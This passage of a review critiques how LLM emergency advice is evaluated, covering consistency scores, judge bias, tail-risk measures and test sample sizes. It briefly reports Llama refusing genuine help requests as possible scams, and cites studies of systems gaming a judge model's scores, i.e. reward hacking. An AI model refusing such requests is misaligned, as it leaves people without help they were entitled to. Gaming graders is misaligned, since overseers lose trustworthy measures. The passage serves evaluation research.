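Telling the judge what to look for improves detection but creates false alarms. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion about fabricated evidence, the judge caught 91% of the planted cases. It also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training ended. New disaster hotlines could cause the same problem, because their numbers would be as unfamiliar to the judge as invented ones.

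The researchers also tried searching for evidence on each claim in an answer. In 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, this method caught about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been wrong, since nobody had verified the original answers. A checker for emergency advice would also need current local sources, because a general web search might not find tonight's road closures.

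Simple pattern matching can do even worse than a judge model. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) found that an automated text measure missed 53 of 57 answers that wrongly implied there was no danger during an official weather alert.

### Warnings drafted by language models

Language models can write public warnings that experts mostly accept. Gonella and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to create more than 100,000 good messages for 13 kinds of crisis, including floods, tornadoes and violent attacks. They gave the model a series of events, the guidelines on tone and FEMA's safety instructions. Two crisis-communication experts reviewed 1,000 of the messages, marked 5 as problematic because the advice was wrong, and made minor edits to another 38, such as changing "loud explosion" to "explosion".

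An error rate of 0.5% is low, but it would mean about 500 messages with wrong advice if it held across the whole set. The researchers say that they did only limited analysis of factual accuracy and that the system should assist experts, not replace them.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a smaller model on two kinds of emergency and tested it on a third, with and without FEMA's instructions. The model described the threat about equally well either way, but its advice on what to do was better with the instructions. A judge model rated the messages written with them better in 74% of comparisons for attacks, 71% for winter weather and 63% for tornadoes. The gap was probably smallest for tornadoes because the model had already learned the standard tornado advice. Without the instructions, a model can write a message that looks like a proper warning but recommends a weaker protective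 action.

Bittle (2026) reports in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that an emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic of where Hurricane Isaias might bring high winds. Laura Myers, who directs a public-safety centre at the University of Alabama, said the graphic was "not meteorologically accurate". Most agencies don't let staff use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts think its use is already widespread. The appeal is understandable, because officials often write in jargon and leave out information the public needs, and a chatbot can fix the wording quickly. But the Alabama graphic shows that it can also add errors.

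It is less clear whether people would trust an AI-written alert. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* summarises two experiments in which 599 residents of China trusted government warnings more than AI warnings. Trust rose further when the two agreed. In Austin, Texas, researchers compared human-written and AI-written weather messages and surveyed residents who speak languages other than English. One of the researchers told Texas Connect that trust in AI is "not uniform across populations".

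Evidence from outside disasters is mixed. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses* describes an experiment in which students rated identical company statements as less credible when they thought AI had written them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that AI labels did not make messages less persuasive, but its messages were about public policy, and people can be persuaded by a message without rating its author highly. If the credibility of the same text can depend on who readers think wrote it, a judge model given only the text can't fully measure the credibility that the professionalism scale is meant to capture.

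Agencies also have to decide whether to tell people that AI wrote a message. In an experiment with 1,500 people, *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) found that saying so at the start made public health messages less credible and reduced the information readers retained by 17%. If people found out afterwards, their trust in the source fell substantially. When messages were of professional quality, readers who weren't told did not suspect that AI had written them.

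## Measuring consistency as low spread

Song and colleagues combined their scores for professionalism, actionability and relevance into a single consistency score for a whole set of answers. They then tried to raise it with a method called fusion, in which a language model writes two answers to the same request and merges them. With Meta's Llama, a plain prompt scored 0.76 out of 1, and the best version of fusion scored 0.94. The fused answers seem better on the whole, but it is less clear that they are more consistent, partly because of how the score works and partly because the model that graded the answers had also guided how Llama wrote them.

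### The requests and the models

The requests are real Twitter posts. The researchers began with 1,013,313 posts sent between 15 August and 12 October 2017 from US states affected by hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria. They trained three classifiers, small models that sort text into categories, to recognise posts expressing a need, and kept the 540 posts that all three picked out. Research assistants also labelled posts, and their labels matched the classifiers' 95% of the time.

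In May 2025, Song, Anik and colleagues published an earlier version of the study as a work-in-progress paper, *Dynamic Fusion of Large Language Models for Crisis Communication*. It gives the same total and dates but describes the posts as coming from six southern states during Hurricane Irma. Texas, which Harvey flooded, was not one of the six. The two papers report identical averages for professionalism and actionability with a plain prompt and with retrieval, so their scores probably come from the same answers.

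Some posts came from people who were not in danger. The earlier paper, for example, illustrates its method with a post asking people to donate supplies to rescue organisations. Other posts asked for food, shelter, medical help or rescue.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral's Ministral-8B. Each has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Both models are far smaller and older than those behind today's main chatbots, so the scores are weak evidence of how those chatbots would perform. The test and scoring methods are more relevant now than the scores.

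### How fusion works

Fusion has four steps:

1. The model answers the post from a plain prompt. The prompt asks for numbered steps, a sentence explaining each one, and contact details where relevant.
2. The same model answers again with retrieval. Software searches FEMA documents by keyword and by meaning, and gives the model the five best matches.
3. GPT-4o mini scores both answers for professionalism and actionability, and a separate program scores their relevance.
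4. The model receives both answers with their scores and writes a new answer that combines their strengths.

The researchers tried several versions of the last step. In the simplest, they asked the model to merge the two answers without showing it the scores. In another they included the scores, and in a third they also specified which qualities to keep from each answer. Weighted fusion worked best with Llama. In this version, they told the model that professionalism and actionability each count for 40% of the final quality and relevance for 20%, and asked it to include an explanation, resources and contact information in every step.

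Retrieval could help with only some of the requests. The FEMA documents included a guide to aid programmes, which is useful to someone who needs temporary housing but not to someone trapped in an attic. The system also had no live data on shelters or roads.

In the last step, the fusion prompts that the paper prints contain the two draft answers but not the original post or the FEMA documents, so the model has to guess from the drafts what the person needed. The weighted prompt also calls for contact information. If neither draft includes a phone number, the model can only supply one from memory or make one up.

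### Calculating the score

The paper reports the judge's three-point scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Each post gets one answer from each method. For each method, the researchers define consistency across all the answers as:

Consistency = 1 − (variance of professionalism + variance of actionability + variance of relevance) ÷ 3

The published scores don't follow this formula. With Llama and a plain prompt, the standard deviations were 0.33 for professionalism, 0.36 for actionability and 0.02 for relevance. Subtracting their average, about 0.24, from 1 gives 0.76, the score in the paper. The variances are about 0.109, 0.130 and 0.0004, and subtracting their average, 0.08, from 1 would give a score of 0.92.

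The published scores for all 16 combinations of model and method in the main results also match standard deviations, not variances. Using standard deviations rarely changes which method ranks higher, but it makes the differences look larger. With variances, Llama's score would rise from 0.92 with a plain prompt to just under 1 with weighted fusion, a gain of about 0.08 instead of 0.18. Standard deviations are a reasonable choice, but anyone who scored another assistant with the printed formula, which uses variances, would make it look too consistent next to the published results.

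Relevance hardly affects how the methods compare. Its average was between 0.79 and 0.81 for every method in the main test, and its standard deviation was 0.02 or 0.03. Because relevance makes up a third of the formula, this low spread raises every consistency score. The largest possible standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.5, when half the answers get 0 and the other half get 1. If both professionalism and actionability varied that much, the consistency score would still be about 0.66. A score of 0.76 is therefore only about 0.10 above the practical minimum.

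The score also mixes several kinds of consistency. The 540 posts differ in the kind of emergency, the wording and the person asking, and chance affects every answer. Because each post contributes only one answer per method, the score doesn't show whether an assistant always fails on the same emergencies or fails at random, which is the difference between assistants B and C in the earlier example.

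### Results

The table gives Llama's average scores, with standard deviations in brackets, and both models' consistency scores. Overall quality is a weighted average of professionalism (40%), actionability (40%) and relevance (20%).

| Method | Professionalism (Llama) | Actionability (Llama) | Overall quality (Llama) | Consistency (Llama) | Consistency (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.74 (0.33) | 0.52 (0.36) | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
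| Retrieval | 0.96 (0.14) | 0.63 (0.33) | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Retrieval with a refined prompt | 0.94 (0.19) | 0.50 (0.14) | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.98 (0.14) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Fusion without scores | 0.55 (0.27) | 0.97 (0.16) | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Fusion with scores | 0.98 (0.10) | 0.77 (0.27) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fusion with scores and instructions | 0.92 (0.19) | 0.99 (0.07) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
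| Weighted fusion | 0.99 (0.07) | 0.99 (0.09) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Weighted fusion gave Llama the highest quality and consistency. Mistral had less room to improve because its overall quality was already 0.90 with a plain prompt. Mistral's results don't clearly support the researchers' conclusion that the judge's scores are essential to fusion. Mistral was more consistent when it merged answers without any scores (0.90) than when it was given the scores with no further instructions (0.87).

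Consistency can rise while advice gets worse. Refining the retrieval prompt raised Llama's consistency score from 0.84 to 0.88, but average actionability fell from 0.63 to 0.50. The standard deviation for actionability also fell, from 0.33 to 0.14, so most answers must have scored exactly 0.5.

The earlier paper also tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size. With a plain prompt, Qwen averaged 0.98 for professionalism and 0.99 for actionability, so fusion could hardly improve its scores. Llama's low starting scores may therefore be due more to the model than to the difficulty of the task, and switching to a different small model could have been a simpler solution than fusion.

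**Temperature.** Song and colleagues tested Llama with the plain prompt at five temperatures. The consistency score was 0.72 at a temperature of 0.4, 0.75 at 0.5, 0.76 at 0.6 and 0.7, and 0.72 at 0.8. The researchers conclude that moderate randomness gives the best balance. But the differences are small, and the researchers don't report repeated tests at each setting, so chance could explain them. A lower temperature makes repeated answers to the same post more alike, but it doesn't necessarily make answers to different posts equally good.

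**Worked examples.** Few-shot prompting, which adds sample answers for several kinds of need to the prompt, worked nearly as well as fusion. Overall quality was 0.95, the same as with weighted fusion, and the consistency score was 0.91. The researchers count the need to write good examples as a disadvantage because the examples may not suit new situations. But the model writes only one answer per request, while fusion needs three answers and four scores from the judge, so fusion takes longer and costs more.

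In further rounds, the researchers merged the fused answers with the original drafts. Consistency rose slightly until the third round and then levelled off.

**Other disasters.** On posts about earthquakes and typhoons, Llama's consistency score was 0.84 with a plain prompt and 0.96 with weighted fusion. Choosing the better of two answers scored 0.91, so fusion's advantage over that simpler method was much smaller than on the hurricane posts. Retrieval with a refined prompt scored 0.73, the lowest in the test. Every answer from weighted fusion got full marks for professionalism, so those marks no longer distinguished better answers from worse ones.

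### Empathy

In the earlier paper, Song and colleagues also scored empathy, using a classifier trained on conversations about mental health. Empathy and relevance each counted for 10% of overall quality. Llama averaged 0.06 out of 1 for empathy with a plain prompt, 0.22 with retrieval and 0.04 with fusion. Mistral and Qwen also scored highest for empathy with retrieval, and all three models scored lower with fusion than with retrieval.

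The researchers acknowledged that empathy and actionability can be hard to balance, and the later paper left empathy out. Someone who has just lost their home might miss it, though someone who needs to get off a roof may not. Including empathy in the consistency formula wouldn't necessarily have exposed a lack of it, because answers that are all equally cold have no spread in empathy.

Llama's average relevance score with a plain prompt also changed, from 0.43 in the earlier paper to 0.80 in the later one, although both papers used BERTScore to compare the answer with the post. The researchers may have scaled the scores differently.

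### Evenly poor answers

To find out why answers varied, Song and colleagues grouped the posts by need, level of detail, emotional tone and formality, then scored Llama's plain-prompt answers in each group. Some of the worst advice had average or high consistency scores.

| Need | Professionalism | Actionability | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or trapped people | 0.50 (0.71) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.76 |
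| Medical help | 0.57 (0.35) | 0.21 (0.27) | 0.79 |
| Emotional support | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.50 (0.00) | 1.00 |

The judge found no practical guidance in any answer about a missing or trapped person and gave them all 0 for actionability. The consistency score for this group was still 0.76, the same as for Llama's plain-prompt answers as a whole. The group apparently had only two posts, since a standard deviation of 0.71 around an average of 0.50 is possible on this scale only if one answer got 0, the other got 1, and the researchers divided by the number of scores minus one, as is common for samples.

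If the better answer had been worse, and had also got 0 for professionalism instead of full marks, the consistency score for trapped people would have risen from 0.76 to almost 1.

Two posts are far too few to show how well Llama handles people who are trapped. But they do show what earns a high consistency score, as do the answers about emotional support, which were only half actionable every time and scored a perfect 1.00 for consistency. Medical answers averaged 0.21 for actionability but scored higher for consistency than Llama's answers overall.

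The groups also complicate the findings about wording. For evacuation requests, the researchers report a consistency score of 0.90 for neutral posts and 0.74 for emotional ones, and they suggest that emotional language may make answers less stable. But the neutral posts all scored exactly 0.50 for professionalism, below the emotional posts' average of 0.68. The neutral group may also have been tiny, because its actionability scores would fit just three posts. For food requests, answers to emotional posts were more consistent, at 0.82 against 0.77. For rescue requests, the difference was only 0.02.

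These comparisons don't isolate the effect of wording, because the emotional and neutral posts came from different people with different problems. Someone in greater danger is likely to write more emotionally.

### High averages force low spreads

When scores have a maximum, a very high average leaves little room for variation. An assistant that averages 0.99 out of 1 can't have many answers that score near zero.

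When scores lie between 0 and 1, their average, m, limits how large their standard deviation can be. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the average of the squared scores is at most m. The variance is the average of the squared scores minus m², so it can't be more than m − m², or m(1 − m). The standard deviation therefore can't exceed √(m(1 − m)), which is 0.50 for an average of 0.5, 0.30 for an average of 0.9 and about 0.10 for an average of 0.99.

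Weighted fusion with Llama averaged 0.99 for both professionalism and actionability. Given those averages and a standard deviation of 0.02 for relevance, the consistency score had to be at least about 0.93. It was 0.94, so it adds almost no information beyond the averages.

Each standard deviation can also be compared with the largest one its average allows. For professionalism, it was about 75% of that maximum with the plain prompt and about 70% with weighted fusion. For actionability, it rose from about 72% to 90%. Rounding makes the fusion figures very approximate, but they give no sign that fusion reduced the spread much beyond the effect of raising the averages.

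People asking for help may not care about this distinction. If nearly everyone gets a good answer, the advice is both better and more even, whatever the statistical reason. But it would be a mistake to count the high consistency score as a second success, separate from the high average.

A consistency score this high can also hide how many people got a useless answer. Weighted fusion's actionability scores averaged 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.09. If there were 540 answers, four could have scored 0, meaning they gave no practical guidance, and the rest 1. The published figures would be the same if one answer had scored 0, fourteen had scored 0.5 and the rest had scored 1.

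### The same judge guides and grades

GPT-4o mini is the only judge model named in the paper. It scores the two drafts, Llama or Mistral uses those scores to write the fused answer, and GPT-4o mini then scores the result. If the judge has a bias, fusion can build that bias into the answers, and the same judge will then score them as improved.

The weighted prompt also closely matches the grading. It gives the model the same 40%, 40% and 20% weights that the researchers use to calculate overall quality. It also tells the model to include resources and contact information in every step, and only answers with contact information can get the top score for professionalism. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving the model the grading criteria.

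*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. The researchers changed a retrieval system so that its answers would appeal to a judge model. The system could get near-perfect scores when it had, or could predict, parts of the evaluation, such as the judge's prompt or the facts the judge was looking for. The researchers recommend keeping the evaluation hidden from the system and scoring the system with more than one method.

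*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar problem in a program that repeatedly revised an AI system to raise the score a judge gave it. The score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the revised system imitated wording that the judge favoured. Its answers had not become more precise, but nobody could have known that from the score.

Fusion optimizes less against the judge's scores than this does, since the model receives only a few scores and usually writes one new answer. However, the researchers also chose their prompt and temperature by comparing scores on the same qualities, which gave the method more chances to fit the judge, and they don't mention setting aside separate posts for the final test.

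### Human ratings

Checking whether people agree that the answers improved is more reliable. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), researchers had a model revise essays using a judge's scores, then had people score the essays on the same criteria and looked for a gap between the two sets of scores. Song and colleagues ran a smaller and looser check. Two doctoral students imagined themselves in a crisis and rated 50 of Llama's answers from 1 to 5 by personal preference, considering professionalism, actionability and relevance. Their paper reports the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

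| Measure | Plain prompt | Retrieval | Weighted fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, scored with the judge | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Preference, rated by people | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Consistency, scored with the judge | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Consistency, rated by people | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The students clearly preferred the fused answers, which is the best evidence that fusion helped. Some of the plain-prompt answers were vague, and Llama refused a few genuine requests as possible scams. Most fused answers had clear steps with short explanations.

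The students' ratings provide much weaker evidence than the judge's scores that fusion made the answers more consistent. Consistency rose by 0.18 from the plain prompt to weighted fusion with the judge's scores, but by only 0.03 with the students' ratings. With so few answers, a difference of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. The retrieval answers were also less consistent than the plain-prompt ones according to the students' ratings, but more consistent according to the judge's scores.

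The two consistency scores aren't directly comparable, because the students gave one overall rating on a five-point scale and the judge scored separate qualities on three-point scales. Even so, a large improvement in consistency should have been easier to see in the students' ratings.

### Phone numbers that only sound right

Neither the judge's scores nor the students' preferences show whether the advice was correct. The paper's example of a highly professional answer tells someone to report a stranded family to 911 or to a National Hurricane Center "hotline" at 1-800-638-6620. According to the National Flood Insurance Program, policyholders call that number to start a claim. The National Hurricane Center lists a different number, in Miami, for general questions.

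Song and colleagues also praise the "reliable references" in the fused answers. Their example gives phone numbers for the emergency management offices of Harris County and Houston, in Texas, but Harris County's *Services Portal* lists the first number as its general customer service line. Houston Community College's *Important Contacts & Resources* lists the second as the city's general 311 line and gives other numbers for both emergency management offices.

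Some of these numbers may have changed since 2017, and staff on the general lines could probably redirect a caller. But redirecting takes time, and if the posts came only from the six states in the earlier paper, nobody who asked was in Texas. In slides for that paper, Song and colleagues described a professional answer as one that "sounds official, reliable, and well-informed". An answer with the wrong number for a real agency can easily meet that description, and a system that gave everyone the same wrong number would score high for consistency.

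## Measuring the worst answers

An unusually good answer lowers a consistency score based on spread as much as an equally unusual bad one, because both are far from the average. But only the bad one hurts people in an emergency. Researchers have several ways to measure bad answers directly, and these can give different rankings of which assistant is safer. The four invented assistants from earlier show why. A always scores 7 out of 10, B is good at everything except drowning, C scores 10 or 4 at random, and D always scores 2.

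### Floors and tails

A quality floor is the lowest score at which an answer is safe and useful enough to act on. The simplest measure is the share of answers that score below it. With a floor of 5 and four equally common emergencies, that share is 0% for A, 25% for B, 50% for C and 100% for D.

*HandsOnAid* (Salvi, Muna and Mushfique, 2026) tested a small first-aid model that runs offline on a phone. Four judge models scored each answer from 0 to 5. An answer that contained any of twelve dangerous instructions, such as giving water to an unconscious person, could score no more than 1, however good the rest was. An answer that only said to call emergency services could score no more than 2, because the researchers designed the app for places that an ambulance may not reach.

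Showing the model a similar question and answer from its training data, a simple form of retrieval, raised its average score only from 2.34 to 2.51, a gain that could be due to chance. But the share of scores of 0 or 1 fell from 25.0% to 13.4%, which the averages barely reflect. The test had only 41 questions, though. At least one judge found a dangerous instruction in 8 answers, compared with 9 before, so most of the improvement probably came from answers that were wrong in other ways.

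Researchers also have to decide how to count blank answers. *IatroBench* (2026) scored the harm that models could cause by leaving out medical advice, and reported the share of answers with a harm score of 2 or more. GPT-5.2's share was 24%, the second highest of six models, but 18 of its 125 outputs were empty, and each received a harm score of 4. Without them, its share would be about 11%, the lowest of the six. Blank answers should count as falling below the minimum acceptable standard, because they give no help to the person asking.

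The share below the floor doesn't show how bad the failures are. B's drowning advice scores 1 and C's bad answers score 4, but each of these answers counts as one failure. The lowest decile shows the difference. It is the score that the worst tenth of answers don't exceed, and it is 7 for A, 1 for B, 4 for C and 2 for D.

Another option is the mean of the worst 5% of answers, which statisticians call conditional value at risk. For these four assistants it matches the lowest decile, but it can catch failures that the decile misses. If 4% of an assistant's answers scored 0 and the rest scored 8, the lowest decile would be 8 and the mean of the worst 5% would be 1.6. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the main reason to train with such a measure, which is that good outputs can offset bad ones in a plain average.

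The result depends on how much of the tail the researcher includes. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that the measure approaches the single worst case as the share shrinks towards zero. If the researcher includes the worst half, B and C tie, because B's 1s and 7s average 4 and C's scores are all 4s. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), training a model on a smaller share should make its responses more cautious. In an emergency assistant, that could mean more over-triage.

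A researcher can also report the average for the worst scenario, which is 7 for A, 1 for B, 7 for C and 2 for D. This is the most direct way to find a weakness like B's, and real models can have such weaknesses. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could cause meaningful harm. Without any reference material, the models chose one of those options 12% of the time on average. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 53% and 97% (33 of 34) of the models did so.

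The same study shows that safety can get worse as accuracy improves. When the researchers replaced simple retrieval with a system that searched and reasoned in several steps, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.1%, and dangerous errors rose from 9.6% to 10.3%.

In a small test, a scenario may score worst only by chance. With five answers per scenario, chance alone would typically bring C's lowest scenario average down from 7 to about 5.7. A researcher can check for this by collecting new answers to that scenario.

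### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k, the chance that an assistant succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If success means scoring at least 5, pass^k is 1 for A, 0.75 for B and 0 for D, for any k. B gets 0.75 because it always succeeds at three emergencies and always fails at the fourth. For C, pass^k is 0.5^k, which is 0.125 for three attempts and about 0.03 for five.

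Programmers often use a more generous measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits code, because a programmer can test ten versions and keep one that works. It doesn't suit emergency advice, because someone whose father has collapsed can't test the advice before acting on it.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and calculate the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026) uses the example of an assistant that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Only one of the 45 possible sets of eight runs avoids both failures, so pass^8 is 1 ÷ 45, or 2.2%. The paper describes this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience.

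That figure is very unstable because k is close to n. Nine successes would have given 20%, and ten 100%. If the assistant's true success rate were 80%, it would serve eight users in a row well about 17% of the time.

The description also holds only if all eight users ask the same thing. Suppose eight people contact B, and each is equally likely to have any of the four emergencies. The chance that all eight get good advice is 0.75^8, or about 10%, even though B's pass^8 is 0.75. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that pass^k is never lower than the average success rate raised to the power of k when attempts share a hidden condition, such as the kind of emergency. A large gap between the two suggests that failures cluster in particular conditions.

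Rabanser and colleagues' measure for repeated runs, outcome consistency, is a measure of spread for pass-or-fail results. If a task's success rate is p, the variance of its results is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². The researchers then average this over tasks. C's true score is 0, but in a test with five runs per scenario it would get about 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures.

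Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents that could use tools such as web search. They attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks from *τ-bench*. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

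The researchers ran every task five times, at a temperature of 0 where the model allowed it. Even so, models that could do a task often failed to do it every time, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled simulated software faults well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Newer models were better at estimating how often they would succeed overall, but on the general tasks they were not noticeably better at recognising which tasks they would fail. An emergency assistant with that weakness couldn't warn people which of its answers to doubt.

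The researchers' overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They also calculated a safety score from how often a model broke rules and how serious the violations were, but kept it out of the average. An agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe the other 1%, and in an average, good scores on the other measures would hide that. The researchers treat any decline in safety as a hard limit. Dangerous emergency advice also needs its own figure, because an average could hide it in the same way.

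### When the measures disagree

The table shows all of these measures for the four assistants. The spread score is 1 minus the standard deviation of the rescaled scores, which run from 0 to 1. Song and colleagues calculate their published scores for each quality in the same way.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | Better of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | Tie |
| Spread score | 1 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 1 | C |
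| Share below a floor of 5 | 0% | 25% | 50% | 100% | B |
| Lowest decile | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 | C |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 | C |
| Worst scenario's average | 7 | 1 | 7 | 2 | C |
| pass^5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0 | B |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B |

B does better on the share below the floor because it fails half as many people as C. It does better on pass^5 and outcome consistency because it treats everyone with the same emergency alike. C does better on the lowest decile and the mean of the worst 5% because its bad answers are less bad. C's worst scenario also scores higher, but only because its failures are spread evenly across emergencies, so no scenario's average is low.

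Which assistant is safer depends on what the scores mean. If a score of 4 means an incomplete answer and a score of 1 means an answer that tells someone not to start CPR, C could be safer even though it fails twice as many people. If both kinds of answer are likely to lead to a death, B is safer.

Changing the floor can also reverse the ranking. If answers needed only 4 points to be worth acting on, C would have no failures, and its pass^k and outcome consistency would both rise to 1, while B would still fail one person in four. Researchers should therefore choose the floor before they see the scores, and report at least one tail measure alongside the share of answers below the floor.

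### How many tests a claim needs

An assistant that answers all 20 test questions well could still fail fairly often. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. For large n, this rate is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests.

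| Independent tests, no failures | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 11 | 24% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 41 | 7% |
| 520 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first-aid test by Salvi and colleagues had 41 questions, 11 of them about life-threatening situations. Even a perfect result on those 11 would have been consistent with a true failure rate of almost one in four. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a clean result on 20 tests of an AI evaluation method and makes the same point, that observing no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate.

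Kaur doesn't conclude that such tests are worthless. About 300 clean results are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, which is useful for common problems. Rare disasters are much harder to rule out. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and confirming that by the rule of three would take three billion hours without one. Nobody could test a chatbot on that scale, so claims about very rare failures need other kinds of evidence.

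An alternative, recommended by Pan and colleagues, is to concentrate tests on the conditions where failures are most likely or most severe, since random tests may seldom include them. For emergency advice, these might be questions about drownings, infants, or a tornado during a flood. The resulting failure rate would show where an assistant is weak, but not how often ordinary users would get bad advice.

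If a test finds failures, researchers should report the counts and a range for the true rate. In *PresenceBench* (2026), human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, or 3.6%, and the true rate could plausibly be from 1.9% to 6.1%. Although one version of the system failed 6 of 72 cases and the plain version failed 1 of 72, the difference was not statistically significant.

The rule of three assumes independent tests, but repeated answers to one question are not independent tests of an assistant as a whole. Suppose a researcher asks an assistant about asthma attacks, floods and house fires 1,000 times each, and it passes all 3,000 tests. The rule of three suggests a failure rate below 0.1%, but the assistant could still fail every time it is asked about drowning, which the researcher never tested.

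Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how much this can matter. They divide the uncertainty in an average success rate into two parts:

Variance of the average = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ runs per task) ÷ number of tasks

Running each task more times reduces only the error from variation between runs, but adding tasks also reduces the error from differences between tasks. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average success rate was 48%. Treating all 400 results as independent gave a standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure for performance on new tasks was 7.3 points.

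Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in their real programming tests. Ranges calculated by pooling all the runs were about half as wide as they should have been for new problems. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the correct range by only 14% for the typical model, and by 23% at most.

Repeated runs are still needed to find failures that happen by chance, as C's do. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer to a certain question one time in ten, three runs will miss it 73% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

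*The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three samples per prompt, because three runs of a small Llama model matched the majority result of 20 runs 95% of the time. But a question that gets a dangerous answer in 2 of 20 runs still has a safe majority, so this standard is too weak for emergencies. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), which used 100 samples per configuration, warns that three or fewer samples don't guarantee that a model is free of failures. Published scores for AI agents too often come from a single run, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026).

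### Who sets the floor

Whether an answer is bad enough to fall below the floor can depend on which country's guidelines the test follows. Salvi and colleagues used first-aid guidelines from Australia and New Zealand, which recommend back blows and then chest thrusts for choking. Their test gives no more than 1 point to any answer that recommends abdominal thrusts. The American Heart Association recommends abdominal thrusts after back blows for a choking child, so an answer that followed its advice would count as dangerous on this test.

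Experts can also disagree about how much harm an answer could do. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had three doctors rate each possible action in 100 medical cases. They counted an error as severe only if all three doctors agreed, and otherwise lowered it by one level. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) instead took the more severe rating when two clinicians disagreed. The same disagreement could therefore make an error count as severe in one study but not in the other. Taking the more severe rating seems better for emergencies, because a doctor who sees a risk of death may have noticed something the others missed.

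Wu and colleagues, using their own rule, found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. A floor based only on a list of dangerous instructions would miss most of these severe errors. The cases were requests for specialist advice, most of them not urgent, so the proportions may differ in emergencies.

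The researchers also scored a hypothetical adviser that recommended doing nothing. Its advice could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, and every model did better. Any minimum standard should rule out advice that is worse than none, but a sensible standard would be stricter, because most people without a model could call an emergency line or look up official instructions.

Judges also need to apply the floor consistently. In the first-aid test, pairs of judge models gave the same score only 53% to 64% of the time, though their scores were usually within a point of each other. If many answers score close to the floor, one-point differences could considerably change the share that falls below it. Judges may agree more easily on separate yes-or-no questions about specific dangers.

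Weighting failures by severity is harder. Rabanser and colleagues gave low-severity violations a weight of 0.25, medium ones 0.5 and high ones 1, so four minor violations count as much as one major one. That may be reasonable for airline bookings, but in emergency advice it would make four vague answers about nosebleeds as bad as one that stopped someone from starting CPR. Pan and colleagues point out that AI agents often have many harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. Larger weights for severe failures would help, but any choice is open to dispute, so researchers should also report the number of life-threatening answers separately.

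Doctors and emergency planners are best placed to judge which answers are dangerous. Whoever runs the assistant and is accountable for the results should decide how many dangerous answers to tolerate. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an AI agent from a trial into regular use. A city that would accept no more than one dangerous answer in 1,000 would need to test the assistant on about 3,000 varied questions without a failure, and would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed.

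## How advice differs between emergencies

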